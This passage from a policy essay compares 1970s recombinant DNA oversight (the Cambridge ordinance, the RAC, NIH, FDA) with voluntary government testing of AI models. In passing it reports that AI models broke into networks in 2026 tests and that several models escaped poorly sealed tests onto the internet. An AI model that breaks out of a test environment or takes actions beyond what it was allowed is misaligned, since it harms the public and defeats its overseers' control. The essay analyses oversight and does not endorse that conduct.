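The same paper offers Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a better example. At a hearing there in the summer of 1976, a protester carried a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. That autumn the city's citizen review board met in public twice a week, and scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their plans to people outside the field. The board asked for a local biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond NIH's rules. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

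Aidinoff and Kaiser think the ordinance helped by giving companies clear rules and winning the public's trust. The ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. The approach would also be harder to copy for AI. Cambridge could protect its residents by controlling laboratories in the city, but a town that bans a model from a local data centre does not protect its residents from the same model running elsewhere.

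#### The stamp of approval

Patricia King complained that the RAC's approval would reassure the public more than it should, and her complaint applies at least as strongly to AI testing. If small developers are right that customers will prefer models the government appears to have approved, companies have a good commercial reason to take part.

It would also mislead people, because the order behind the White House framework set a threshold only for cyberattacks. A hospital that buys a reviewed model might assume officials checked whether it gives safe medical advice. *Watermarking Without Standards* calls this "symbolic compliance", in which a company signals safety without giving the government much real control. UK AISI partly avoids the problem when it publishes what went wrong in a test instead of a simple pass.

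#### Is a regulator ready to take over?

Lilly cooperated with the RAC knowing that it would later need the FDA's permission to sell insulin. The United States does not generally require AI developers to get permission before selling a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares several systems of AI oversight on six measures, such as accountability. It rates voluntary commitments by AI laboratories as failing on four of them, and the FDA's oversight of AI in medicine as failing on none.

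The lack of a regulator might help voluntary testing survive. The RAC lost oversight of field tests, and then of gene therapy, partly to agencies with legal powers, and CAISI has no such rival yet.

This also exposes a flaw in the conclusion that testing will become marginal unless a law supports it. For field tests, legal support for review made the RAC marginal, because the legal powers belonged to the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. A new AI law could likewise make CAISI marginal by giving its job to another body. That would not necessarily reduce safety, since the EPA examined the ice-minus bacteria much more carefully than the RAC had.

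### Are estimates of the risk rising or falling?

NIH relaxed its laboratory rules largely because experience was reassuring, and gene therapy later followed a similar path. Cargill (2026), in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, describes growing pressure to reduce oversight as knowledge and experience increased. If AI turned out to be similarly harmless, the decline of voluntary testing would not matter much.

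The early experiments with mice were reassuring about recombinant DNA, but the evidence on AI from 2025 and 2026 has so far been worrying, at least for cyberattacks. That evidence includes the tests of Mythos Preview and the later break-ins by three companies' models.

The break-ins show that models can now do real damage of a kind that was mostly hypothetical a few years ago. But they cannot be used to estimate how often tests go wrong. Companies were running more tests with more capable models, and may have become more willing to report what went wrong, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each test had become safer.

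Expert opinion is weaker evidence. The October 2025 letter shows that some AI scientists were very worried, but its signers are not a representative sample. The Future of Life Institute also published a poll in which the public generally agreed with the letter, but a poll cannot measure how dangerous a technology is.

Reassurance may also come more slowly in AI, because developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones. Biologists worked with the same feeble strain of *E. coli* for years, so each safe experiment was evidence that the next would be safe. A test showing that last year's model could not break into a power company's network is only weak evidence that this year's model can't.

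The value of a partial review also depends on the size of the possible harm. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe of that size should therefore expect little from a review, voluntary or not, that catches only some of the dangerous models.

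### Models that never leave the company

The RAC's rules applied from the first experiment. A biologist had to choose the right containment before making a new organism, even if it would never leave the laboratory. The American framework for AI, by contrast, starts in the last weeks before release, so its timing is closer to the FDA's approval of a finished drug than to the NIH Guidelines.

A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without any government review, and if it never releases the model, the review never happens. The model could still cause harm while helping to write the company's software, for example, or it could reach the internet from a badly sealed test, as several models did in 2026. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from misuse by employees or from the model's own actions.

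The RAC could not keep up with thousands of cloning experiments, and it solved this by writing general rules and leaving routine cases to local biosafety committees. Government testers might likewise be unable to keep up with every experimental version of every AI model. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes borrowing the RAC's structure for AI, with stricter review for riskier work.

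The White House accord of September 2026 partly resembles the oversight of recombinant DNA research, because its promises cover training as well as release. But a university's biosafety committee worked under NIH's published rules, and NIH could withdraw the university's grants. The AI companies will choose their own auditors, and the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores the auditors' findings.
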